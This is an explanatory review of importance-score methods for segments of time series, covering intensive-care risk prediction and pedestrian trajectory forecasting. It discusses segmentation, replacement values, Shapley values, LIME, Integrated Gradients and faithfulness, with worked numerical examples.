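# Importance Scores for Segments of Time Series: Explaining Predictions in Healthcare and Autonomous Driving

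## Time series predictions and importance scores

A time series is a sequence of measurements of the same thing at successive moments, such as a patient's heart rate overnight or a car's position as it crosses an intersection. Machine-learning models use time series to predict, for instance, whether an organ is about to fail or where a pedestrian will walk. Many of these models are neural networks, which have thousands or millions of internal numbers, too many for a person to follow from input to output. Researchers therefore look for ways to show which parts of the input a prediction depended on. Most often they use an attribution method, a procedure that gives each part an importance score, which is a number representing its influence on the prediction.

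A time step is one moment of measurement, and a channel is one quantity that a series follows over time, such as blood pressure or speed. A segment is a run of consecutive time steps, in one or more channels, that a method treats as one unit, such as the blood pressure readings between two and three in the morning. Segmentation is how a method divides a series into segments. Most attribution methods give post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training for a model that provides no explanation of its own.

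### An intensive-care task and a driving task

Several research groups work on the same intensive-care problem from the University Hospital of Bern in Switzerland. Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, built an early-warning system from the hospital's records. Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021), in *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, turned the records, which cover more than 33,000 admissions, into a public set of prediction tasks. One task is to predict circulatory failure, in which the blood no longer supplies the tissues properly. A patient counts as being in failure when lactate, a sign of oxygen shortage, exceeds 2 millimoles per liter and either mean arterial pressure is below 65 millimeters of mercury or the patient is receiving a drug that supports the circulation. Every five minutes, unless the patient is already in failure,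 the model estimates the probability that failure will begin within the next 12 hours. The task covers up to seven days of a stay, or 2,016 time steps. *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) reports that 25.6 percent of patients have an episode and only 4.3 percent of time steps carry a positive label.

The driving task covers a much shorter time span. In *Argoverse 2*, Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) published 250,000 traffic scenes from six US cities, each 11 seconds long with ten time steps per second. A model receives five seconds of position, velocity and heading for the road users around a self-driving car, together with a map of lanes and crosswalks. It forecasts where a chosen road user will go in the next six seconds. Planning software uses such forecasts as its main input when it selects the car's path. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under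 Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026) tests forecasting methods on 24,984 of the dataset's scenes, without the map. The road user is a vehicle in 22,932 of these scenes and a pedestrian in 1,589, so an average over that test set is a poor measure of how well a method forecasts pedestrians' movements.

### Choosing the number to explain

An attribution method explains one number, which someone has to choose. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, write every time series task as P(Y | x≤t), the probability of an output Y given everything measured up to time t, where Y depends on the task.

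When a model classifies a whole series, Y is a category and each series gets one prediction. In one task from the Bern benchmark, for example, the model predicts 24 hours after admission whether the patient will die in intensive care. The importance scores explain the predicted probability of one category, and each series has one set of scores.

The circulatory-failure model produces a new probability at every time step, so a risk estimate needs a time attached to it. The estimates at 3:10 and 3:15, for example, have separate sets of importance scores. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, work on this task with 231 channels, and a single prediction has 465,696 scores. Scoring every prediction in one patient's week would produce about 939 million. Roughly half of those should be zero, because the model has no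 access to measurements from after the moment of prediction. The rest still need to be summarized, and Yadav and Subbian found no clear rule for merging the sets.

Importance scores also differ in whether they explain the level of risk or changes in it. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, explain changes. Their method, FIT, scores new observations by how well they account for the shift in the model's predicted probabilities since the previous time step. If a patient's risk has stayed at 80 percent all night, no new reading gets a high score, so a nurse who wants to know why the risk is 80 percent needs a different method.

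In forecasting, Y is a sequence of future values. A path of 60 positions with two coordinates each contains 120 numbers, which must be reduced to one before an attribution method can be applied, such as the pedestrian's predicted distance from the curb after three seconds or the probability of a path that crosses the road. The importance scores depend on which number is chosen. For example, a pedestrian's slowing in the last half second may matter a lot for where she will be one second from now but very little for which side of the street she ends up on.

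### Signs and replacement values

Suppose the model puts a patient's risk at 40 percent, and her blood pressure fell during the past hour. One way to score that hour is to replace its readings with other values and run the model again. If the risk comes out at 15 percent, the hour gets a score of plus 25 points. This score is signed, so a segment that lowered the estimate would get a negative score. An unsigned score keeps only the size, so it doesn't show whether a segment raised or lowered the estimate. *TimeSliver* (2026), a method for classifying series, computes separate positive and negative scores for each segment. A negative score has a different meaning in FIT, where it means that an observation, taken alone, makes the approximation of the model's new output worse, whether the risk rose or fell.

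The values that go in place of the overwritten ones are the replacement values; papers also call them the baseline or the background. Every score is relative to them. For the simplest kind of model, a weighted sum of its inputs, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give a score in closed form:

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Here βᵢ is the model's weight for input i, xᵢ is the input's value, and μᵢ is its average, which serves as the replacement value. An input equal to its average scores zero, whatever its weight.

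With more complex models, the choice of replacement value is harder to see and can do more damage. Zero is a common choice. Yèche and colleagues rescale most channels so that zero is the average reading, which makes it an ordinary value in those channels. In raw units, however, a blood pressure of zero means that a patient has no circulation, and a velocity of zero means that a pedestrian is standing still, which is strong evidence about where she will be next. Shapley values, which average a part's effect over all the orders in which the parts could be added, also depend on replacement values.

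### Why segments

The most direct design gives every channel at every time step its own score, and *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes it as the dominant one. The resulting scores are hard to interpret, partly because neighboring values carry nearly the same information. In the Bern data, Yèche and colleagues fill each gap with the last measured value, so a blood test that nobody repeats for four hours appears as 48 identical numbers, and overwriting one leaves 47 copies. A pedestrian at ordinary walking speed moves about 14 centimeters between time steps, so a missing position can be inferred from the ones before and after it. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that removing a single measurement does not remove its effect. Each time step can therefore score close to zero even though the stretch as a whole determined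 the prediction.

Importance scores for single time steps also tend to be scattered across the series. *TimeSeg*, which proposes a segment-based method, describes such explanations as fragmented and confusing to users. Yadav and Subbian worry that assigning importance to isolated time steps leads readers to mistake signs of treatment for signs that a patient is getting worse.

Clinicians think in episodes, such as "onset of tachycardia" (an abnormally fast heartbeat), rather than in single points such as "timestep 47", to use De Felice and colleagues' examples. Interviews offer some support for this. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital. Those in intensive care wanted to see the change in the patient's state that had led to a prediction. However, all ten already knew something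 about machine learning and were responding to imagined systems. The interviews show what they preferred, but not that segment scores would help them.

Scoring segments instead of single points could solve many of these problems. Overwriting a whole segment removes a value together with its copies. Hour-long segments would cut the 465,696 scores for one prediction to 38,808, and a segment can coincide with an event that has a name, such as a drop in pressure or a pause at the curb. *TIMING* (2025) makes a related technical argument that runs of values, and not only single points, carry meaning, so its procedure hides or keeps whole runs.

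Segment scores often have to be converted to scores for single time steps, because the usual tests work at that level. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) recommends dividing each segment's score evenly among its time steps. If a segment of 12 time steps has a score of 0.24, each step gets 0.02. If each step got the full 0.24 instead, the scores would add up to 2.88, and long segments would look far more important than they are.

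Importance scores for segments depend heavily on where the segment boundaries fall. *TS-MULE* (2021), an early method for explaining forecasts, was designed to address the problem that fixed-width windows can split a meaningful stretch in two. *TimeSeg* still finds little consensus on what makes a segment interpretable. Long segments also make the scores less precise, because if only ten minutes of an hour-long segment were decisive, the same score still covers the other fifty.

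Scoring segments does not answer a more basic objection. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods* argues that what matters to a time series model is how a value at one time influences other variables later, and that a single score per part discards these relations. In intensive care, for example, heart rate and blood pressure that change independently can indicate instability, while changes that go together are not necessarily a concern, according to Tonekaboni and colleagues. A segment that spans both channels can contain this pattern, but its score does not show that the mismatch was what mattered. De Felice and colleagues prefer to build models from the concepts experts use, so that nobody has to translate a highlighted stretch of data into a clinical event afterwards.

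### What the model used and what looks right

If an explanation highlights an hour of falling blood pressure, it will look right to most doctors, whether or not the model used that hour. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

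Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection to the model's reasoning. So neither expert approval nor better performance by users is evidence of faithfulness. They apply the same standard to models that produce their own explanations, whose faithfulness also has to be tested.

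In medicine, an explanation can easily be faithful to the model but implausible to a clinician. Some of the models in the Bern benchmark receive both the measurements and how often staff took each one. Staff probably test more when they are worried. If a model relies on that habit, a faithful explanation gives a high score to the frequency of testing, which a clinician may find bizarre. But anyone deciding whether the model will work in a hospital with different routines would want that explanation.

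Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so tests of faithfulness rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the prediction changes when the highly scored parts are removed. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation would pass every such test and called for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models.

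Even a perfectly faithful importance score describes the model, not the patient or the road. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, then computed Shapley values with body mass index added to the list. When they filled in missing values without regard to the known ones, body mass index scored zero, as it should for an input the model never received. When they filled in values that fit the known ones, it received a nonzero score because it is correlated with the other inputs, including waist size. They call the first approach true to the model and the second true to the data, and each did better on a different test. On a loan model, changing the features ranked highest by the model-true scores lowered the predicted risk of default much further than changing those ranked highest by the data-true scores. In a search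 for 40 causal genes among 1,000, with simulated drug responses, the data-true scores found more of the causal genes. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) favors the true-to-the-data approach because it is meant for cases where nobody can query the model.

Safety questions usually require examining the model, which favors scores that accurately reflect how it makes predictions. These scores do not establish what causes outcomes in the world. A high score for a drug that supports the circulation may only mean that doctors give it to patients who are already deteriorating.

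### Four uses

*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) said that the benefits of explanations still had to be proven in practice. The evidence needed to prove them depends on what the explanation is for.

Developers and regulators can use importance scores to find faults before a model is released. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) compared two neural networks that predict when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The networks were almost equally accurate (86.5 and 87.1 percent), but their importance scores differed, with one network giving age and gender almost no weight and the other giving them more. McDermid and colleagues caution that the low weight does not make the first network less biased, but the difference gives a regulator something to ask about. This use requires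 scores that are faithful across many cases, and the people who study them must find real faults. Yadav and Subbian present their own work as a tool for debugging models, not for use at the bedside.

A clinician responding to an alarm has little time to judge one prediction. Whether importance scores help has to be tested in an experiment that compares people who see the scores with people who see only the risk, and measures how often each group accepts correct alarms and rejects false ones. Scores can be faithful to the model without improving these decisions. This use may hardly exist in self-driving cars, since McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers could do much with an explanation that arrives while the car is moving.

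*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), a proposal for Britain's National Health Service, recommends that hospitals compare a deployed model's importance scores over time to detect shifts in its reasoning or its reliance on particular data. This works only if the scores are steady when nothing has changed, because an attribution method whose scores vary from run to run would set off the same warning.

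After an accident, investigators have plenty of time to study a single event. They need the recorded input, the exact version of the model and scores that are faithful for that case. Scores that are faithful on average over a test set are of limited help. Investigators can also rerun the model with the suspect segment altered. If the scores show that a pedestrian's last two steps toward the road had no effect on the forecast, the next question is why the model learned this. McDermid and colleagues argue that the people who chose the data and trained the model have to answer such questions.

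## Scoring segments by removing them

Removal-based attribution methods divide a time series into segments, overwrite some of them with replacement values and run the model again. After enough of these queries, they convert the changes in the prediction into one score per segment. They don't need access to the model's internal numbers. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) designed *TimeSHAP* for bank-fraud detectors that might be accessible only through an interface that takes an input and returns a score.

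### Where to cut

Equal-length segmentation divides a series into a chosen number of segments without regard to the data, and their lengths differ by at most one time step. *TS-MULE* includes a variant, exponential segmentation, in which each segment is about 2.7 times as long as the one before it. The longest segment covers the most recent readings, which the designers wanted to emphasize. The drawback is that these readings, which often matter most for an alarm, then share a single score.

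Change-point segmentation puts the boundaries where the series changes its behavior. One version, in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023), a study of models that monitor machines, chooses the boundaries that minimize

Σ (xₜ − x̄ₛ)²

summed over all time steps, where x̄ₛ is the mean of the segment s that contains time step t. If a patient's blood pressure stays near 80 for five hours and near 60 for the sixth, the sum is smallest with a cut at the drop. Binary segmentation finds the best single cut, then looks for the next one inside the resulting parts, and continues until it has enough segments. Bottom-up segmentation starts with many short segments and merges neighbors. All of these rules depend on the data and none on the model, which might ignore the drop in pressure and respond to a slow rise in heart rate that has no clear change point. In *An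 Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, the number of segments affected the quality of the scores more than the rule for placing them.

A method can use the same segment boundaries for every channel or cut each channel separately. Sharing boundaries reduces a week of hour-long segments in the Bern data from 38,808 to 168. But shared boundaries cannot fit a patient whose blood pressure drops at 2:10 and whose lactate result arrives at 3:40. Cutting each channel at its own change points fits both events, though some channels may then have many more segments than others. *ShaTS* (2025), a method for explaining alarms in industrial equipment, has a setting that treats each sensor's whole history as one segment. The resulting scores show which sensor mattered but not when. The method computes 44 scores in this setting however long the history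 is, so its running time hardly grows.

### Choosing the replacement values

An on/off pattern z contains a 1 for each segment that keeps its readings and a 0 for each segment that the method overwrites. For a time step t in segment s, the model receives

x̃ₜ = zₛxₜ + (1 − zₛ)bₜ

where bₜ is the replacement value. Besides zero, the usual choice for b is an average, which can mean two things. Bento and colleagues use each channel's overall average at every time step, which produces a flat line. *An Empirical Evaluation* also tests the average of all training series, which has its own value at each time step and so keeps any shape that the training series have in common. For a pedestrian approaching a crosswalk, the flat line would hold her at one spot for the whole segment, with jumps at both ends that no person could make. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*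 warns that replacement values may create unrealistic inputs. A changed prediction may then mean only that the model handles impossible inputs badly.

To avoid the jumps, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, draw a straight line between the readings at the two ends of the gap:

bₜ = x_start + (t − start)/(end − start) × (x_end − x_start)

In their test on heartbeat recordings, using zeros instead made the scores only slightly worse at locating the part of the heartbeat that experts consider decisive. The straight line also has a serious flaw, because it can't remove a steady change. If a patient's blood pressure falls steadily from 80 to 60 over an hour, replacing that hour with the line leaves the data unchanged, so the hour scores zero even if the fall caused the model to raise the alarm. The same happens when a pedestrian walks toward the road at constant speed.

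*SSET* (Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling, 2024) explains a classifier that detects emotional states from body sensors. It replaces each removed segment with real readings from training examples of other states. The method first swaps whole channels to find the ones that matter, then overwrites one short window at a time within those channels, widening the window until the prediction drops far enough. Because the method keeps the examples that lower the prediction most, its scores measure how much a different but realistic segment could have changed the result, which is more than an average replacement would change it.

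### Three ways to compute a score

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk from twelve hourly readings, and a method divides them into segment A (the first four readings), segment B (the next six) and segment C (the last two). With all readings in place, the predicted risk is 0.8. It is 0.1 when the method overwrites both B and C, 0.3 when only B keeps its readings, and 0.2 when only C does. Overwriting A never changes the prediction. The scores have to account for the 0.7 difference between 0.1 and 0.8.

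One-at-a-time removal overwrites each segment in turn and leaves the rest alone. If v(S) is the prediction when only the segments in the set S keep their readings, and N is the set of all segments, the score of segment i is

rᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

A scores 0, B scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and C scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The scores sum to 1.1, well above the total change of 0.7, because B and C raise the risk mostly in combination and the method counts the combined effect in both scores.

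LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, queries the model on many on/off patterns and fits a weighted sum to the answers. It chooses the numbers w₀ and wᵢ that minimize

Σ π(z) [f(x̃) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ]²

where the outer sum runs over the patterns, f(x̃) is the model's prediction for the overwritten series, and π(z) is the weight of a pattern. Each wᵢ is the score of a segment. LIME gives more weight to patterns that leave most of the series intact, since the aim is to describe the model's behavior near the original input. How fast the weights should fall is up to the user. If the weight halves with every overwritten segment, a fit over all eight patterns gives B 0.47 and C 0.37. With equal weights, the scores are 0.4 and 0.3. With weights that fall very steeply, they approach the 0.6 and 0.5 of one-at-a-time removal. A setting that few readers of an explanation would ever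 see can therefore change a score by half.

The Shapley value of segment i, its average effect over all orders of adding the segments to a fully overwritten series, is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of segments that do not include i, n is the number of segments, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in S come before i. Adding B before C raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.2. Adding B after C raises it from 0.2 to 0.8, an effect of 0.6. B's score is the average, 0.4. C's effects are 0.1 and 0.5, so its score is 0.3. The two scores add up to 0.7, the total rise in risk from 0.1 to 0.8, and this property is called completeness.

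Now suppose that either B or C alone is enough for a risk of 0.8, for example because falling blood pressure and rising lactate can each set off the alarm. Overwriting only one of them leaves the risk at 0.8, so one-at-a-time removal gives both a score of zero, and a clinician would conclude that neither mattered. The Shapley value of each is 0.35.

| Method | B and C mostly act together | Either B or C is enough |
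|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time removal | B 0.60, C 0.50, total 1.10 | B 0, C 0, total 0 |
| LIME, weight halves per overwritten segment | B 0.47, C 0.37, total 0.83 | B 0.23, C 0.23, total 0.47 |
| Shapley value | B 0.40, C 0.30, total 0.70 | B 0.35, C 0.35, total 0.70 |

One-at-a-time removal and Shapley values disagree only because the segments interact. In *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022) derived the Shapley values for an autoregressive model, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. Their formula matches the one Chen and colleagues give for weighted sums in general. In such a model, the effect of each earlier value does not depend on which other values are present, so removing one value at a time gives the same scores with much less computation.

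LIME and the Shapley value are also closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed in 2017 that LIME's fit produces Shapley values if the weight of a pattern that keeps k of n segments is

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments from n. Their method, KernelSHAP, is the basis of several of the methods below. The formula is infinite for the untouched series and the fully overwritten one, so the fit has to match the model exactly on those two. Among the rest, it favors the extremes. With twelve segments, a pattern that keeps one segment counts about 250 times as much as a pattern that keeps six. Villani and colleagues point out that for long inputs the weights involve numbers too small for a computer to represent, and the calculation fails.

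### Dividing a score by the segment's length

Many tests, and many charts, need a score for each reading, which *An Empirical Evaluation* obtains by dividing each segment's score evenly:

φₜ = φₛ / |s|

where |s| is the number of readings in segment s. In the example in which B and C act together, each reading in B gets 0.067 and each reading in C gets 0.15.

The order is now reversed because B is the more important segment, but C's readings are more important on average. A clinician who wants to know which episode triggered the alarm needs the segment scores. A removal test that overwrites the top tenth of all readings has to rank single readings, and the divided scores are fairer for that. Division doesn't change the ranking when all segments have the same length, and *An Empirical Evaluation* found practically no effect in that case. The gains were largest for segmentation methods that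 produced a mix of very long and very short segments. SSET instead adds a bonus that shrinks as the window gets longer, so the shorter of two windows with the same effect scores higher.

Dividing a segment's score evenly among its readings assumes that they contribute equally, but nobody tested the readings separately. The whole effect of segment C may come from its last reading. Cutting C in two would show this, but it can also change the Shapley values of the other segments.

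Villani and colleagues also combine scores from successive predictions, the problem for which Yadav and Subbian found no clear rule. For each time step, they add up its scores from every prediction whose input includes it. They expect the total to peak at events that influenced many predictions. If the scores are signed, a reading that raised some predictions and lowered others could have a total near zero.

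### The number of queries

Computing the exact Shapley value for n segments requires querying the model on all 2ⁿ on/off patterns. That means 8 queries for three segments, 4,096 for twelve, and about 4 × 10⁵⁰ for the 168 hour-long segments of a week in intensive care. Removing one segment at a time would take 169 queries for the same week. *Interpretable manifold learning for T-wave alternans assessment with electrocardiographic imaging*, a study of heart signals that often have more than 500 samples, gives this amount of computation as one reason for not using the standard Shapley calculation.

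Sampling takes fewer queries but only estimates the scores. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) starts from a fully overwritten series, restores the segments in a random order and credits each one with the resulting change in the prediction. It averages these credits over M random orders, which takes about M × n queries. In the example, an order with B before C credits B with 0.2 and C with 0.5, and the reverse order credits them with 0.6 and 0.1. Averaging over only a few orders can therefore rank the two segments wrongly. Checking for completeness would not reveal this error, because the credits add up to 0.7 in every order.

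The other way to reduce the number of queries is to use fewer segments. TimeSHAP merges the oldest time steps, on the assumption that they seldom matter. It splits the series into an older and a more recent part and computes the exact Shapley values of the two, which takes only four queries. The split starts next to the most recent event and moves back in time until the older part's score falls below a threshold. Everything before that point becomes one segment, and each later event gets its own score.

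Bento and colleagues tested the merging on 1,000 sequences of bank-account events that a fraud model had flagged. The median sequence had about 139 events, and their budget of 32,000 queries covered only a tiny fraction of its possible patterns. Merging with a threshold of 0.025 cut the median length to 14 and raised the share of sequences short enough for exact calculation from 10 to 58 percent. In one flagged sequence of 286 events, the method merged the oldest 277. The highest score, 0.48, went to a change of account settings four events before the transaction under review, while the transaction itself scored 0.001. This matched a type of fraud the analysts knew well, in which a thief changes the settings, logs in and then moves money.

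Across ten runs, merging reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, which is still too much variation for monitoring a deployed model. The merging rule uses the older part's combined score, so if one early event raised the risk by 0.2 and another lowered it by 0.2, the sum is zero and both disappear into the merged segment. Old readings in intensive care may be less dispensable than old bank transactions, because a diagnosis from the first day can matter all week.

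*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) merges neighboring time steps into windows throughout clinical time series. For series of 120 hourly time steps, merging every ten into one window cut computing time by 80 percent compared with KernelSHAP. A dynamic version uses short windows where the scores are high and long ones elsewhere. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a country will default on its debt. The width of the important windows could show whether the model responded to a year of decline or to a shock in the last week. But the dynamic version needs rough scores to determine where to use shorter windows, so it could miss a short event whose effect is averaged out over a long window. *TSHAP* (Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2025) instead slides a window along the series, so it does not depend on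 one set of boundaries.

### Boundaries from repeated patterns

Fixed windows keep the computation manageable, but TS-MULE is designed to use segments that mean something to a person, as a word or a patch of similar pixels does when LIME explains a text or an image. Its "slopes" version uses the matrix profile, which records how far each short window is from the most similar other window in the series. The method cuts the series where this distance jumps the most, because a jump suggests that a familiar pattern has given way to an unusual one. Another version divides the range of values into bands and starts a new segment whenever the series crosses into another band. For blood pressure, a cut when the readings enter the lowest band is close to how a clinician would describe the event. However, the bands are based on the distribution of the values and may not match a medical threshold such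 as 65 millimeters of mercury.

*TS-MULE*'s evidence for these segmentations is mixed. In forecasts of air pollution from 24 time steps, equal-length segments worked well. In forecasts of road traffic from 72 time steps, the slopes version did better. For one of the three traffic models, none of the new segmentations seemed to work, possibly because that model was much less accurate than the others. A series of 24 time steps has few places to put a boundary, so careful placement may help only in longer series.

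LIMESegment (2022) also applies LIME but chooses segment boundaries differently. Its segmentation procedure, NNSegment, assumes that every reading belongs either to a repeating pattern or to an anomaly. It divides the series into small windows and finds the most similar other window for each. If two adjacent windows have different closest matches, it puts a boundary between them. It treats each channel separately. The procedure suits repeating signals, such as heartbeats, better than five seconds of a pedestrian's path, which contain little to compare.

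*Time is Not Enough* (2024) treated LIMESegment as the state of the art among methods that explain single predictions without access to the model, but questioned whether time segments are the right units. A model may respond to a frequency that runs through the whole series, such as a tremor or an irregular rhythm, and no single time segment contains it. The study therefore divided series by both time and frequency and altered one part at a time. Scores for these parts were more faithful on average than scores for time segments for every method tested in both forms except KernelSHAP.

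### Channels that change together

Most of these methods cut the series along the time axis and either treat all channels as one block or score each channel separately. Kim and Park designed GroupSegment-SHAP for predictions that depend on several channels changing together during an interval. Their method first measures how strongly the channels in each pair depend on each other in the training data, including nonlinear relations, and sorts the channels into groups. In recordings of the heart's electrical activity from twelve leads, or viewing angles, it found eight groups. Four of these paired leads such as V2 and V3, whose electrodes sit side by side on the chest.

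The method then cuts each channel group into intervals separately. For every possible boundary, it compares the distributions of the readings before and after, and accepts the boundary if the difference is larger than is usual in randomly shuffled data. It repeats the search within each part. Each interval in a channel group becomes one segment, and every reading belongs to exactly one. The method overwrites segments with channel averages and estimates each segment's Shapley value by sampling.

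In an experiment on electricity transformers, Kim and Park removed parts of the method and measured how much the model's error grew when they overwrote the highest-scored readings. The full method scored 25.9, compared with 23.3 with fixed-width intervals and 18.2 with ungrouped channels. Grouping the channels therefore seems to have contributed more than choosing where to cut, although ungrouping also raised the average number of segments from 24 to 41. Explaining one series took 0.47 seconds with 50 samples, compared with 2.0 seconds for TimeSHAP and 0.53 for WindowSHAP. At that speed, explaining all 2,016 predictions in a patient's week would take 16 minutes, though the Bern task has 231 channels and the transformer data have seven. The method also did best at recovering patterns that Kim and Park had planted in artificial data, but they acknowledge that giving these patterns the shape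 of group segments may have favored it.

The groups come from the training data and stay the same for every patient, even one whose heart rate and blood pressure have stopped moving together. Kim and Park tried recomputing the groups for each interval on artificial data in which the relations between variables changed midway. Recomputing them improved recovery by about 2.5 percent but took 1.7 times as long.

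### Characteristic shapes and their context

Change-point rules find places where a series changes, whether or not the change is relevant to the prediction. Huang and colleagues' ShapeX instead looks for shapelets, short shapes that distinguish classes of series, such as the sharp spike in a heartbeat. It learns a small set of them by training a separate network to tell the classes apart, penalizing shapes that are unlike real stretches of data or too similar to each other. To explain a prediction, it slides each shapelet along the series and uses the stretches that match closely enough as segments. It then overwrites these segments with straight lines to compute their Shapley values. To make fewer queries, it considers only combinations of segments connected, directly or indirectly, to the one it is scoring, so it could miss the joint effect of two distant segments.

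Huang and colleagues found that replacing the learned segments with equal-length ones made the scores worse on two real datasets. On heartbeat recordings with expert annotations, ShapeX reached 0.72 out of 1 for how well high scores pick out the annotated time steps, compared with 0.66 for the best earlier method. The annotations mark the part of the heartbeat that cardiologists look at, so a high result measures plausibility. It is evidence of faithfulness only if the model also relies on that part. Huang and colleagues call their scores causal, meaning that they measure the effect of overwriting a segment on the model's prediction, not on the patient. That effect still depends on the replacement values. Their version handles one channel at a time, and users have to choose the number and length of the shapes and the threshold for a match.

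ShapeX looks for the same shapes in the same way in every series, but a shape can mean different things in different circumstances. A spike in heart rate is normal during exercise and may be alarming at rest. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, build on ShapeX's approach but make the choice of segments depend on the whole series. CoLaX also learns a set of shapes and measures how well shape k matches the series at time t, which gives a number Aₜₖ. A second part of the network summarizes the series as a whole and adjusts this number:

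A′ₜₖ = wₖ Aₜₖ (1 + αcₜ)

Here wₖ is the relevance of shape k in this series, cₜ measures how clearly the readings around time t fit one of the typical backgrounds the network has learned, and α sets the strength of this context's influence. Stretches where A′ₜₖ exceeds a threshold become segments. The context affects only which stretches qualify. The segments' Shapley values come from querying the model being explained, as in ShapeX.

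On four artificial datasets with planted patterns, CoLaX located the patterns 30 percent better than ShapeX on average. When Zhang and colleagues fixed each shape's weight across all series, the average result fell from 0.89 to 0.64, so adjusting the weights to each series accounts for much of the gain. On the annotated heartbeats, the difference was small (0.74 against 0.72), and ShapeX was better on two of the three measures. An extension to two channels did best on two of three measures in an artificial test.

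The final output of CoLaX omits some of the information in its calculation. Each time step receives the largest absolute score of any segment that covers it, so the signs are lost, long segments keep their full score at every time step, and the output doesn't show which context made a shape relevant. CoLaX never overwrites the time steps outside the chosen segments and gives them a score of zero. If a hospital model relies on a recording artifact that resembles none of the learned shapes, CoLaX will not reveal it. A developer could check for this by overwriting everything outside the chosen segments and seeing whether the prediction changes.

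## Scoring segments with gradients, learned masks and built-in scores

Removal-based methods need many queries because each query tests only one on/off pattern. If the model is a neural network whose internal values are available, a single backward pass can instead compute the gradient for all 465,696 inputs of a Bern prediction. The gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes as each input value changes. Some other methods learn which readings to keep, and others build a model that produces importance scores along with its predictions.

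### Gradients along a path

A gradient describes only very small changes. If low blood pressure has pushed a patient's estimated risk to 99 percent, a slightly different reading may hardly change the estimate, so the gradient is close to zero even though the pressure caused the alarm. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradients over a gradual transition from the replacement values x′ to the actual input x:

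IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's prediction. As α increases from 0 to 1, every input moves from its replacement value to its actual value. Software approximates the integral with a limited number of steps.

An example is F = x₁x₂ at the point (2, 3), with zeros as replacement values. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 3 along the path and averages 1.5, so x₁ scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, so x₂ scores 3 × 1 = 3. The scores add up to 6, the full prediction, so completeness holds. Removing one input at a time would give each input a score of 6, because setting either to zero makes the product zero.

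The Shapley values are also 3 and 3 here, but the two methods don't always agree. For F = x₁x₂² at the same point, Integrated Gradients gives 6 and 12, while the Shapley values are 9 and 9. They differ because the Shapley calculation only compares an input's presence with its absence, while Integrated Gradients also accounts for how steeply the prediction rises in between.

For time series, the usual path runs from all zeros to the actual readings, and *TIMING* identifies two problems with it. The path multiplies every reading by the same α. Halfway along, a blood pressure that fell from 80 to 60 now falls from 40 to 30, and a heart rate that rose from 90 to 120 now rises from 45 to 60. Each channel keeps its shape and its timing relative to the others, so the gradients never show how the model would respond to the falling pressure without the rising heart rate.

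The other problem is that the training data may not include such inputs, so the model's gradients there may mean little. How serious this is depends on the units. In the Bern data, where zero is the average reading in most channels, the path leads toward an average patient. For a pedestrian whose positions are measured from her starting point, the halfway input is the same walk at half speed, which is realistic but has the same shape.

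TIMING's solution is to leave some segments intact while the rest of the series shrinks. If M is 1 for a reading that shrinks and 0 for one that stays, the score of the reading at time t in channel d for one choice of M is

xₜ,d × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αMx + (1 − M)x)/∂xₜ,d dα

and the final score is the average over random choices of M in which that reading shrinks. To save time, the algorithm draws a new M at every step along the path instead of following a whole path for each M:

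1. Shrink the whole series by the current α.
2. Pick n random segments, each in one channel and with a random length, and restore their actual readings.
3. Compute the gradient and discard it for the restored readings.
4. Move to the next α and repeat.
5. For each reading, average the gradients that remain and multiply by its value.

On hospital records with 48 hourly time steps and 32 channels, the default is 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours, and explaining the prediction for one patient takes about 0.04 seconds.

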